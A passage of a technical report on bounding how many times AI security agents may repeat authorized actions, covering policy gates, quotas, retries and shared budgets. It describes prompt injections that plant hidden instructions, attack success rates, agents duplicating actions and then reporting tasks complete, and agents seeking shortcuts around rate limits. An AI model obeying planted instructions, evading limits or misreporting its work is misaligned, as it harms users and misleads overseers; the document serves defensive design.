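2. The agent finds the email, which lists further tasks. The model proposes a new policy that also permits reading other messages and posting to the chat service.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), and an expansion when it allows anything that *P* did not.
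4. A narrowing takes effect automatically. An expansion, like this one, needs approval, which can come from a person or from a standing setting.
5. One of the other messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule that permits this, the solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against such hidden instructions on two benchmarks. With a setting that approved every policy expansion, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, chat, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. These results are good, but none of the tasks involved responding to a cyberattack.

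Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval. But the set does not limit how often the agent may make each call, so the agent could isolate all 4,000 workstations without the set growing. A rule can limit the length of a list inside one call, so it could refuse a request that names 300 machines, but it would still permit 300 requests that name one machine each. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not protect against attacks that stay within the privileges a task requires. Such attacks seem to include tricking an agent that has the right to isolate machines into isolating too many.

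The agent needs a policy that changes as its tasks change. In an experiment with pairs of tasks, *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) compared a policy fixed at the first request with one that a model rewrote for each request. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with the fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with the rewritten one. But rewriting has a weakness, which is the paper's main subject. In long sessions, agent software replaces the conversation with a summary to save space, and if the summary replaces the user's request, the model may write a different policy.

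Models also make mistakes when they write policies, and the gate will strictly enforce a wrong rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses Progent among other defenses, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured how often models make mistakes when they write a policy in a single attempt. The prohibition was faulty in 62.5% of the policies that were supposed to forbid something. Typically the model made refusal the default but wrote no explicit prohibition, so the action remains possible if any other rule permits it. Models also left out the required condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership, so a rule about "the assigned nurse" could become a rule about every nurse. In the company's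 case, permission to isolate the workstation named in an alert could become permission to isolate any workstation. These figures describe the simplest way of using a model, and the paper proposes a more structured method to avoid such errors.

Checking a policy's form is easier than checking its meaning. In *Reparo* (2026), after models repaired their policies using error messages from the policy language's checker, the checker accepted 99–100% of them. But the policies matched the expected decisions less often when those decisions depended on more conditions. A rule that depends on the action, the machine, the agent's confidence and the number of machines already isolated has four such conditions.

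A policy language could include a limit on how many times an agent may repeat an action, and a model could set it. But a request to contain an outbreak doesn't specify a limit, so if 500 machines appear to be infected, the model will probably set it at 500. If a bad detection rule flagged those machines by mistake, the same error would cause the isolations and set the limit too high to prevent them.

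### One cap for everything

A cap on the total number of actions of all kinds removes the need to predict what the agent might do. The company could require a review after its agent takes 50 actions. The cap would cover scripts, addresses that nobody has registered yet and tools that the company adds next year. Agent software often has a similar limit for other reasons. The basic agent that Shi and colleagues describe stops after a maximum number of steps so that it can't run forever.

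A single cap on all actions has the drawback of counting a log search the same as a disk wipe. Suppose an ordinary investigation takes 40 log searches and ends with one isolation. A cap of 50 would stop the agent early in its second investigation. Completing 20 investigations between reviews would require a cap of 820, which would also allow the agent to perform 820 isolations.

Combining the cap with classes removes most of this problem. The company could leave reading unlimited, allow 20 reversible changes between reviews and require approval for every deletion. Those three settings cover all 12 actions and need no revision when someone adds a thirteenth, as long as the staff put it in the right class. The script runner has to go in the class of the most harmful action a script can take, which will inconvenience people who use it mainly to copy logs. The company could also give actions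 different weights within one total.

A cap would not stop an agent from deleting a message and then emptying the quarantine, because that takes only two actions, fewer than any useful cap would allow. To prevent it, the company needs a rule about the order of actions, like those in the Sapien gate, which depend on what the agent has already done.

### Official guidance and common practice

Official guidance discusses permissions at length but has little on how often an agent may use them. The joint guidance that CISA announced on May 1, 2026 mentions rate limits twice, once as a way to restrict an agent's use of computing resources, interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity, and once as a feature of secure infrastructure. It never applies them to repeated use of an authorized action. It advises organizations to restrict permissions to the exact "resources, operations and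 timeframes needed", but not to limit how many times an agent may perform an operation.

Some of its other recommendations could catch an agent that isolates too many machines. The agencies recommend monitoring that compares an agent's behavior with a baseline and can pause the agent. They also want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. A sudden run of isolations would probably stand out against a baseline, but the company would still have to decide how many are too many.

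Guidance that covers every kind of agent, from calendar assistants to power-grid software, can't reasonably be expected to give a numerical limit, but the agencies could have advised organizations to choose one. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agency that takes this literally might see no need for a rule about mass isolation, because its agent shouldn't be isolating machines at all.

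The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging about defensive uses in July, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. It expects agents to become a powerful aid to defenders, and it wants organizations to define explicit limits on what agents plan and carry out on their own. It doesn't give a numerical limit or specify whether organizations should set one.

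The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks the industry how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session about the project. NIST has also proposed adapting its general catalog of security controls to single agents and groups of agents.

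OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends narrow permissions in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its examples include letting an agent read a database but not change it, and preventing an agent that summarizes email from sending or deleting messages. Permissions like these restrict what kinds of action an agent may take, but not how many times it may take them.

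Many organizations have no written AI policy to which they could add a numerical limit on an agent's actions. For its 2026 survey, the SANS Institute polled 536 security and IT practitioners and, separately, 57 senior security leaders. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, 39% use it informally with no policy, and 13% want to use it but have not started. Because the question covered all security uses of generative AI, most commonly log analysis, the results do not show how many organizations let agents isolate machines without rules. A strict policy might also lack a numerical limit.

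Asked the same question, half of the leaders and 36% of the practitioners reported a formal program for managing AI risk. Bromiley suggests that some programs may exist mainly on paper. Forty-two percent of teams use generative AI to write security policies, so some of the programs' documents may be AI-generated.

Automatic response is already common, and 39% of practitioners named it as a use of AI. When asked where they would trust AI to make decisions without human involvement, 37% chose incident response but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real, even though a response is only sound if the threat is real.

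## What counts as repeating the same action

Suppose the hypothetical company's policy now allows its agent to make 20 isolations between reviews. The gate can't enforce this limit until somebody defines what counts as one isolation. It could count the agent's calls, the machines cut off from the network or the incidents the agent responds to. It could also keep a separate count for each agent or a single count for the whole company.

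If the agent isolates 20 workstations with 20 separate calls, counting calls gives the same answer as counting machines. Other cases are harder.

| What happens | Calls | Incidents | Different machines | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call isolates a group of 300 machines | 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| A call times out, the agent resends it, and one machine loses its network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent isolates a machine, an analyst releases it, and the agent isolates it again | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
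| The agent isolates a machine and also shuts off its port on the network switch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 outage, but 2 changes to undo |

An effect is one change in the world, such as one machine going from connected to disconnected when the agent isolates it. Effects are the best unit to count for most purposes, because employees lose working time when their machines go offline, regardless of how many requests the agent made. They are also the hardest to count, because the gate has to decide whether to allow a call before the call has any effect.

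### One call with many effects

Microsoft's *Isolate machine*, the manual page for Defender's isolation call, sets a limit of 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. Each call names one machine, so counting calls is nearly the same as counting isolations. At that pace, isolating all 4,000 of the company's workstations would take more than two hours. In *Bulk Isolation Using Defender for Endpoint API*, a post on Microsoft's customer forum, a customer planning for mass isolation looked for a way around the limit by asking whether the call would accept a device group's identifier in place of a single machine's. If it did, one call could isolate hundreds of machines. An agent with a limit on calls and 300 machines to isolate would have the same reason to look for a shortcut.

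Some products can isolate many machines with a single request. Swimlane's *Disconnect Agents* explains how to connect Swimlane's automation software to SentinelOne, a competitor of Defender. It describes a request that isolates every machine matching a filter. (The "agents" in the title are SentinelOne's monitoring programs, one on each machine.) A gate that counts calls would record one use, whether the filter matched one machine or all of them.

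Google once erased the disks of many of its own servers when its automation repeated a shutdown request. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes a routine test of the automation that retires servers. The test included two consecutive requests to shut down the same small installation, which Google was about to retire anyway. The first attempt failed. When the automation ran again, its query for the machines in the rack returned an empty list. The automation passed this list to the machine database as a filter, but the database treated it as no filter and applied the command to every machine. This queued every machine in such installations worldwide for disk erasure.

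The on-call engineers disabled their team's automation, but the erasure took less than an hour. Google's large installations were managed differently and could handle the traffic, so users noticed little more than slower responses. Engineers restored most of the lost capacity within three days and expected the rest to take another month or two.

A cap of 20 requests would not have helped, because there were only two. A limit on list length would not have helped either, because an empty list is below any maximum. Some software still treats an empty filter as "everything" by design. According to Kibana's *Bulk unenroll agents*, part of the reference for Elastic's management software, programmers should leave the query empty to act on all agents.

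A gate can avoid this problem by turning the filter into a list of machines before it makes a decision. It should refuse an empty filter, count the machines on the list, and then give the tool that list rather than the filter, because more machines could start to match the filter between the check and the isolation. Missing information is generally a poor reason to allow an action. In another accident that Google describes, automation assumed that a machine with an unused first disk had no storage set up and was safe to erase. Engineers had deliberately left those disks unused to make a database faster, and the automation wiped all of the database's data, though Google still had copies elsewhere.

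Google blamed the disk erasure on a lack of sanity checks in the automation. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, by two Google engineers (Perot and Schulman, 2018), describes a broader safeguard. It begins with what appears to be the same accident, although in this version an engineer was trying to erase one rack by hand. In a second accident, a script meant for retired switches matched all the equipment balancing traffic into Google's data centers. The two bugs were unrelated, but both caused damage through the same process for retiring machines.

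Google therefore made such processes get approval from a central service called SRSly. Before a program changes a machine, it tells the service which entity it will affect and the change it will make. The service checks the request against its constraints, such as a limit of 1% of a certain kind of equipment going out of use in an hour, and records each approval. Because the record is organized by machine and type of change, it doesn't matter which program makes the request. Perot and Schulman credit the service with preventing many outages but give no figures.

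### Retries and late effects

When a call times out, the agent can't tell whether the request was lost or only the reply. Microsoft's *Handling REST API errors* advises programs that use Defender to resend a request after a server error. Resending an isolation request is usually harmless because isolation is idempotent, meaning that isolating an already isolated machine changes nothing. Wiping a laptop is not idempotent in practice, because a second wipe order that arrives after staff have rebuilt the laptop erases their work.

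If the limit counts calls, an isolation that the agent has to request twice would count as two actions. On an unreliable network, the agent could reach its limit of 20 after isolating only 10 machines.

Counting only confirmed effects causes the opposite problem, because it misses pending orders, and an order for an offline laptop can stay pending for days. Some products keep trying until the machine returns, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail*, a support article from the security company Red Canary. An agent could order the isolation of 500 closed laptops on a Saturday with no confirmed effects, and all 500 would lose their network connection on Monday morning.

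The gate has to count orders that are still pending. It can reserve one unit of the allowance when it lets a call through, and return that unit only if the order fails or expires. It must also treat a resent call as the same order, or the agent will use two units for one machine.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents can avoid duplicating actions just by being careful. The study used nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Over 25,930 runs, Li caused various faults and compared the agents' behavior with a hidden record of what each service had done. The results depended heavily on the type of fault. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again.

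When the request took effect after a 90-second delay, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and sent it again just before the original arrived. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, because the agents saw no error. Agents did better on services that gave them no way to check, because they usually asked a person instead. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

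Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem of slow requests. A slow request that hasn't taken effect looks the same to the agent as a lost one, because both produce a timeout and then a check that finds nothing. An agent that always finishes the job after a lost request must resend it within some time *T*, so it will resend a slow request, and cause a duplicate, whenever the delay is longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time an effect takes to show up in a check. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour before checking still allowed duplicates in 16% of runs.

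A more reliable solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it resends the request. The service can then recognize the copy and ignore it. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. Li did not test security tools, and a repeated isolation usually does less harm than a repeated charge to a customer's card. But an isolation order that waits three days for a laptop to come online is delayed far longer than any request in the experiment.

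### Semantic replay

A retry can also use the same permission twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token, *z*₁. The agent uses it to transfer the money, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. A system that records only that *z*₁ has been used may issue a new token, *z*₂, and the money is then transferred a second time, even though each token worked only once, as intended.

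Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, which means using an authorization more often than its budget allows, even if every token is single-use. To prevent it, the system needs a way to identify the action that doesn't depend on the token. They define the action's identity as

*σ* = (*P*<sub>u</sub>, *h*<sub>c</sub>, *h*<sub>a</sub>, *R*),

where *P*<sub>u</sub> is the user, *h*<sub>c</sub> identifies the operation, *h*<sub>a</sub> identifies its complete arguments and *R* is the resource it affects. In the example, these are the account holder, "transfer", the amount and recipient, and the account. The authorization is then

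*α* = (*σ*, *e*<sub>u</sub>, *b*),

where *e*<sub>u</sub> is the user's confirmation and *b* is the budget, the number of times the action may happen. Here *b* is 1. The identity leaves out which agent makes the request and in which session, so an agent that restarts or hands the task to another doesn't gain a second transfer.

The system should keep three numbers within the budget: how many uses it issues, how many it admits for execution, and how many effects occur outside it. If everything works, then

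*N*<sub>effect</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>admit</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>issue</sub> ≤ *b*.

Their software, CapLease, enforces this with a permanent ledger in which each permitted use has its own slot. A slot goes through three states.

1. **Issued.** The ledger creates one record for the action and the user's confirmation. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no additional budget.
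2. **Prepared.** Before calling the tool, the agent's software claims the slot in a single indivisible step, so two programs that try at the same moment can't both succeed. The ledger gives the slot an idempotency key and saves this before the call goes out. The company can revoke a slot before this step, but not after it.
3. **Committed.** The tool carries out the action and returns a receipt with the same key. The ledger checks the receipt and closes the slot.

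If the receipt never arrives, the slot remains prepared, and the software resends the call with the same key instead of claiming another slot.

This protects the user only if the bank recognizes the key. Suppose the bank makes the transfer, but the connection fails before it can send the receipt, so CapLease resends the call. A bank that recognizes the key returns the earlier result, but one that ignores keys makes a second transfer, even though the ledger has issued and admitted only one use. CapLease could refuse to resend, but then a lost request would never go through. When Xu and colleagues tested a tool that ignored keys, it produced duplicates.

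They also measured how often agents cause this situation. They tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

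When a system tracked only tokens, it issued a new one for every duplicate request. CapLease prevented all the duplicates, and so did an ordinary server-side ledger with the same records. The protection therefore comes from keeping the records, not from CapLease's format. In a separate comparison, Progent allowed every repeated use.

CapLease also stayed within larger budgets of 2, 5 and 10. Across 12,000 simulated crashes and restarts, there were no duplicates as long as the tool recognized keys. The ledger's steps took less than a millisecond on average, which is quick enough even for a defense against fast attacks.

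The ledger works only as well as it recognizes equivalent calls. In a test with 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect, it initially treated 13.9% of the pairs as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. In another 324 pairs, where the effects differed, the rules never treated the two calls as the same action.

CapLease would stop the company's agent from using one approval to isolate workstation 0417 twice. It would not stop the agent from isolating 4,000 workstations once each, because the identity *σ* includes the target, making each workstation a separate action. Resending the order for 0417 and sending a new order for 0418 are both repetitions in everyday language, but only the new order should use up more of the company's limit.

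The same kind of ledger could enforce the limit with some changes. The company could treat its signature on the grant as the confirmation, define the action as "isolate a workstation" without naming a particular workstation, and set *b* to 20. Each slot would then record its own target, so a retry for 0417 would reuse its existing slot, while an order for 0418 would take a new one.

### Two tools with the same effect

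Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary software repeats a failed request unchanged, whereas an agent may make a new plan. It might change the arguments, split the request into several or choose a different tool, and the new attempt no longer carries the original identifier.

Suppose the company's agent can disconnect a workstation through Defender, the network switch or the firewall. If each tool has its own limit of 20, the agent can disconnect 60 workstations before anyone reviews its work. One tool can also have different effects on different targets. Microsoft notes that its isolation call triggers containment for a device that Defender doesn't manage. A gate that classifies actions by the name of the call would record the containment as an isolation.

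Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that a gate should check effects and not just the interface through which an agent requests them. They adopt Zhou and Zhang's proposal for an effect contract, which describes what a tool actually changes. Someone has to recheck the contract whenever a new version of the tool comes out. In the company's case, the contracts for all three tools would include "disconnects a workstation", and the gate would count all of them toward the same limit of 20. The switch's contract would need more detail, because shutting off one port disconnects one workstation but shutting off the whole switch might disconnect 48.

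An error in the contract makes the count wrong. When Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabeled tools that change things as read-only, their system allowed unsafe actions in 9,302 of 9,584 test cases. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how well their model works in operation.

The company also has to decide which effects are similar enough to share a limit. Disabling an employee's account and isolating her laptop both stop her from working, so both could reasonably count toward a limit on employees cut off. Deleting a phishing email from 4,000 mailboxes is harder to classify because it is one decision with 4,000 fairly minor effects. The company should probably count deleted messages separately from employees cut off, and treat all copies of one email as one message. To choose the unit for any action, it can ask what someone would have to restore if the action was wrong.

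### Several agents with one limit

If the company runs three copies of its agent during a busy week and each copy may make 20 isolations, the company has allowed 60. In Wei and Xiong's example, a user wants one item, but two agents may each make one purchase, so together they buy two.

Agents that share a limit on an action need a shared record of its uses, even if each agent has a narrow permission. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one use of it remains, and the permissions don't determine which agent gets it. In Zhou and Zhang's version of the purchase example, the first agent reserves the right to buy the item, so the second can't buy it.

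To reserve an action under a shared limit, the software has to check the count and increase it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the agents have used 19 of their 20 isolations and two of them check the count at the same moment, both will find one left and isolate a machine, bringing the total to 21. Wei and Xiong prove that a shared limit holds under simultaneous requests if reservations are made in one indivisible step. CapLease applies the same principle when one agent delegates to another, by taking the second agent's budget out of the first agent's.

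Every agent must be able to reach a shared count, but an attack may disrupt the network that connects them. The company could divide the limit of 20 among its offices in advance, say 10, 5 and 5. An office that loses its connection could then continue within its own share, although it couldn't use what the others had left.

A per-incident limit, like the five-workstation limit in the template for security teams, is also weaker when the agent itself groups alerts into incidents. The agent can then get a new allowance by assigning an alert to a new incident, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit.

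### Automation outside the agent's control

Even a count that covers all the company's agents can leave out actions by the security product they use. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, studied two agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a small security model from Cisco, working alongside Microsoft Defender on a test network of eight machines. The agents chose which of Defender's protective rules to turn on, and an automated attacker then tried to break in. Defender's own automatic response stayed on throughout, at its default setting of full automation.

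Over eight trials, the rules the agents chose produced 51 recorded blocks, and Defender's own automation produced 4,707. A counter attached to the agents would have recorded about 1% of the total. The agents' rules produced five of seven blocks in one trial and none of 926 in another.

The thousands of blocks would count as a single containment if counted by account, because Defender had contained essentially one user account and recorded a block each time the attacker tried to use it in certain ways. The figure of 51 is probably too low, because Defender reports some of the agents' rules at most once an hour for each program. The study also can't show what share of isolations a counter for each agent would miss, because the agents chose settings and didn't isolate machines themselves.

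It does show that Defender takes response actions on the same machines without the agent's involvement. In early trials, alerts left over from previous tests led Defender to isolate machines and contain accounts, until Prinos and Brush began clearing the alerts between runs. The amount of automatic action was also unpredictable. In two tests two days apart, with the same settings and no rules from the agents, automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991.

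Suppose Defender has isolated 15 of the 60 workstations in the company's call center. The agent's count is still zero, because Defender's own actions don't go through the agent's gate. The agent then isolates another 20, which is within its limit, and the call center has lost 35 of its 60 workstations. To prevent this, the gate would have to query Defender for the number of machines currently isolated, regardless of who or what isolated them, and include them in a company-wide total.

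A company-wide total lets one system use up another's allowance. If a bad detection rule makes Defender isolate 20 healthy machines, the agent can't isolate an infected one. An attacker could deliberately provoke Defender into doing this.

The company therefore needs two counts. The agent's own count helps an analyst notice when the agent is behaving strangely, and the company-wide count limits how many employees lose network access at once. When the company-wide limit stops the agent, the analyst needs to see which system used up the allowance. Otherwise she may make the same mistake as the analysts in Enriquez's account, who thought Defender's own restrictions were a spreading attack.

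## Permissions that are used up: limits on the total number of uses

The hypothetical company's limit of 20 isolations between reviews is a quota, the total number of effects a grant allows before it is used up. The gate has to allow the twentieth isolation and refuse the twenty-first, but the two requests may differ only in the workstation's identifier, and neither includes the number of earlier isolations. The gate therefore needs authorization state, a stored record of how much of the grant the agent has used.

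### Rights that run out

Traditional access control keeps no such record. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu describe its core as a table of who may do what to which object. They note its presumption that "the right enables repeated access until it is explicitly revoked". The company's first rule, which let the agent isolate any workstation, worked this way. Park and Sandhu proposed a broader theory, usage control, in which using a right can change the facts that the next decision depends on. In one of their examples, a customer's account balance falls by the price of each e-book she opens.

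Park, Zhang and Sandhu, in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, distinguish facts that an administrator changes, such as a security clearance, from facts that the system changes as a side effect of use, such as a balance. The count of isolations has to be the second kind, because the agent could isolate hundreds of machines before an administrator updated the count by hand.

A gate with a counter is a simple program, and theory confirms that it is enough. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it when it is about to break a rule. The policy must be a safety property, which means that every violation happens at some definite step and nothing the program does later can repair it. If *P*(*σ*) means that a run *σ* obeys the policy, and *σ*[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of that run, the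 condition is

if *P*(*σ*) is false, then *P*(*σ*[..*i*]) is false for some *i*.

A quota of 20 meets this condition because every run that breaks the quota contains a twenty-first isolation. Basin (2012) also includes history-based access rules among those a monitor can enforce.

In Schneider's main example, a program may send messages until it reads a file, but not afterwards. The monitor needs two states, one before the file is read, when it allows messages, and one after, when it blocks them. A quota of 20 needs 21 states, one for each count from zero to 20. Schneider requires the monitor to keep its state where the program can't change it, since an agent that could reset its own count would have no limit.

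A monitor can't force anything to happen. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a shop that has taken a customer's payment from doing anything else until it delivers, but it can't make the shop deliver. Likewise, the company's gate can guarantee that the agent never isolates more than 20 workstations between reviews, but not that it isolates the infected ones. A quota of zero would also satisfy the limit, but the agent would be useless because it couldn't isolate any workstations.

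The company also has to decide where to keep the count. If the limit is written only into the permission itself, such as a signed digital certificate that lets the holder open a door once, the holder can get around it by copying the certificate, since every copy has a valid signature. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), solved this by naming a "ratifier" in each certificate, an online server that must approve each use and keeps the count. Each approval applies to one particular request, so the holder can't save it for another. The researchers developed the method for a system at Carnegie Mellon in which people open office doors with their phones.

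Bowers and colleagues also wanted to prevent wasted uses. For example, a moviegoer shouldn't lose her money if the theater has no seats left. When a request depends on several such certificates, their protocol ensures that either every ratifier records the use or none does.

### Whether a policy language can count

Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gate, can compare a count with a limit but can't keep the count. The company could write a Cedar rule that permits isolation when the request's context includes a count of fewer than 20 isolations since the last review. Another component has to keep the total and supply it with each request, as with the daily payment cap in Uchibeke's sample credential. That component also has to reserve each use before the tool runs, so that two simultaneous requests can't both take the last one. If the count is missing, the gate should refuse the request,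 because otherwise a broken counter would remove the limit.

The authorization library Casbin documents a usage-control mode in which using a resource can update the attributes of the user or the resource. A programmer could store a count of uses in such an attribute, but would still have to define what increases it and when.

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) measured part of this extra work by comparing their own policy language with CaMeL, a defense that tracks where an agent's data came from and where it may go. CaMeL's policy engine had no quotas, so they wrote the quota bookkeeping themselves. Both versions made the correct decision in all 384 test cases, which included retries and reused approvals. But the code connecting CaMeL to the task had nine changeable fields, compared with one for Agenra, where the quotas are part of the policy. A company can therefore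 add a quota to an engine that lacks one, but the extra code could contain mistakes.

### How Agenra charges a grant

Agenra combines a policy language with a gate that enforces the policies. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. In the main example, an agent has to prepare a public version of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. A document may contain a hidden instruction to send the private version, use another address or send the report again.

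Each grant in Agenra specifies an action, the resources it may affect, any restrictions on the arguments and a quota. The quota is one unless the policy sets a different number or "unlimited". One list of grants defines what the user permits, and a separate list defines the most that the application permits. Both lists must cover every effect, and each has its own counters. If the user permits two sends and the application permits one, the gate refuses the second send.

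When the agent proposes a call, the gate charges the grants as follows.

1. It works out the call's effects. A message to two recipients has two effects, even if both addresses are the same.
2. For each effect, it goes down the user's list and provisionally takes one unit from the first grant that matches and has any left. It does the same with the application's list.
3. If either list can't cover every effect, it refuses the whole call and charges nothing.
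4. If both lists cover everything and the call passes the other checks, such as whether the data is public, it makes the charges permanent.
5. Only then does it run the tool. If the tool fails, the charges remain.

Because the gate finishes one call before it starts the next, two calls can't claim the same unit.

Failed attempts deliberately count toward the limit. The gate may have no record of whether a failed send reached Alice, so returning the unit could lead to a second message. The moviegoer in Bowers and colleagues' example would object to this rule, and some products don't follow it. Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI, restores a user's message allowance when a message fails.

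The better choice for the company depends on the action. Suppose the isolation service breaks down for ten minutes and the agent tries to isolate 20 workstations. Under Agenra's rule, the agent would use its whole quota without isolating any of them, possibly during an attack. Returning a unit after each confirmed failure would avoid this. Counting uncertain attempts against the quota makes more sense for laptop wipes and payments, where a repeat does more harm.

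### When a wider permission blocks legitimate work

When permissions have quotas, adding a resource to one can stop the agent from doing something it could do before, which cannot happen without quotas. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The first grant allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first grant so that it allows one deletion of either object.

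| Attempted deletions | Original grants: B once, A once | Widened grants: A or B once, A once |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | The gate allows both | The gate allows both |
| A, then B | The gate allows both | A uses up the first grant, so the gate refuses B |
| A, then A | The gate refuses the second | The gate allows both, one under each grant |

The change blocks a legitimate sequence and permits a forbidden one. It would also be easy to miss, because a reviewer who checks the deletions separately will find that the new policy still permits each one, and a test that happens to delete B first will succeed.

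The same thing could happen to the company. Suppose one grant allows five isolations in the finance department and the next allows 20 in the call center. An administrator widens the first grant to cover both departments, perhaps to give the agent some flexibility. During an outbreak in the call center, the agent isolates 25 workstations there and has no isolations left for finance.

If the company had widened only the user's grants, Agenra's second list would prevent half of this problem. The application's list would still allow only one deletion of A, so the gate would block the second. But the gate would also still block B after A, because the user's list would have no unit left for B. A separate company-wide list is therefore a useful protection against excess, provided the same person doesn't edit both lists in the same way.

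A better method of choosing which grant to count each use against can't solve the problem in general. Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, studied licenses that let a music player play certain songs a limited number of times. They proved that any method that has to choose as each song is played will sometimes allow a sequence of songs under one license but refuse the same sequence under a more generous one.

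When two grants cover the same action, the gate may have no basis for choosing which one to use up. For example, one grant might let the agent delete A or B once, and another might let it delete A or C once. When the agent deletes A, the gate has to count the deletion against one of the grants. Using up the first means the agent can no longer delete B, while using up the second means it can no longer delete C. The right choice depends on whether the agent will later need to delete B or C, which isn't known yet.

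Barth and Mitchell offer two solutions. One is to use only licenses from a restricted set where this problem never arises. The other is to let the player reassign an earlier song to a different right. Reassigning the earlier deletion would let the agent delete A and then B under the widened grants, but it would still let the agent delete A twice. The company's simplest option is to avoid overlapping grants and give each kind of effect one quota, although this rules out shared allowances that an administrator created on purpose.

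Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues applied their checker to an example from an industry standard for music licenses. One license allows one play of song *a*, *b* or *c*, and another allows one play of *d* and has an expiry date. The standard uses the dated license first when both apply. Adding *a* to the dated license raises the number of permitted sequences of up to two songs from 11 to 15, but the listener can no longer play *a* and then *d*.

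#### Checking a change before it takes effect

Agenra can check a proposed change to the grants before the company adopts it. The checker compares the old and new counters and tries to prove that whenever the old grants would have enough uses left to allow an effect, the new ones would too, however long the sequence. Some changes pass based on their form alone, such as raising a quota, adding a grant at the end of the list or swapping two grants that don't overlap. If the checker can't find a proof, it reaches no conclusion, since the change may still be harmless.

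Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checker on 51 revisions that they had written themselves, including all 24 orders of a four-grant policy. It certified all 21 revisions that preserved every legitimate sequence and none of the 30 that blocked at least one. The researchers confirmed each loss by running the blocked sequence. The checker also certified a real change to Dyad that raised a free allowance from five messages to ten. Checking a change usually took about a tenth of a second. These results don't show how many of the changes that companies actually make would pass.

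A company wants a change to preserve legitimate work without allowing unwanted actions. In the report task, raising the quota for address lookups from one to two is harmless because it lets the agent check Alice's address again before sending. Raising the quota for sends to two also preserves every sequence that worked before, so the checker certifies it. But the agent can now send the report twice if a reviewer approves the second message, and the task was to send it once. To catch this, the company would need to state separately what must never happen and test for it.

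Agenra has a second tool for this purpose, which searches possible sequences of calls for a forbidden one, and it found the second send. The search takes less than a second for sequences of up to six events but more than two and a half minutes for up to eight. At that rate of growth, exhaustively searching 20 isolations mixed with other actions would be impractical.

### Budgets in AGENTCAP and AGATE

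Two other systems from 2026 put usage limits into an agent's permissions, but neither limits the total across all of them.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that issues a signed token for each approved request. The token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, how many calls it allows and when it expires. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. Anyone with the right key can check the signature without contacting the issuer, but the gate itself still has to track how many calls remain, for the same reason that Bowers and colleagues needed a ratifier.

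An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent. If the first token has budget *b* and expiry time *e*, the new one must satisfy

*b*′ ≤ *b* and *e*′ ≤ *e*,

with the same action and resource. This prevents any single token from growing. On its own, it doesn't prevent the total from growing, because an agent with a budget of 20 could give 20 to each of three others. To prevent that, the gate would have to subtract what the agent gives away, as CapLease does.

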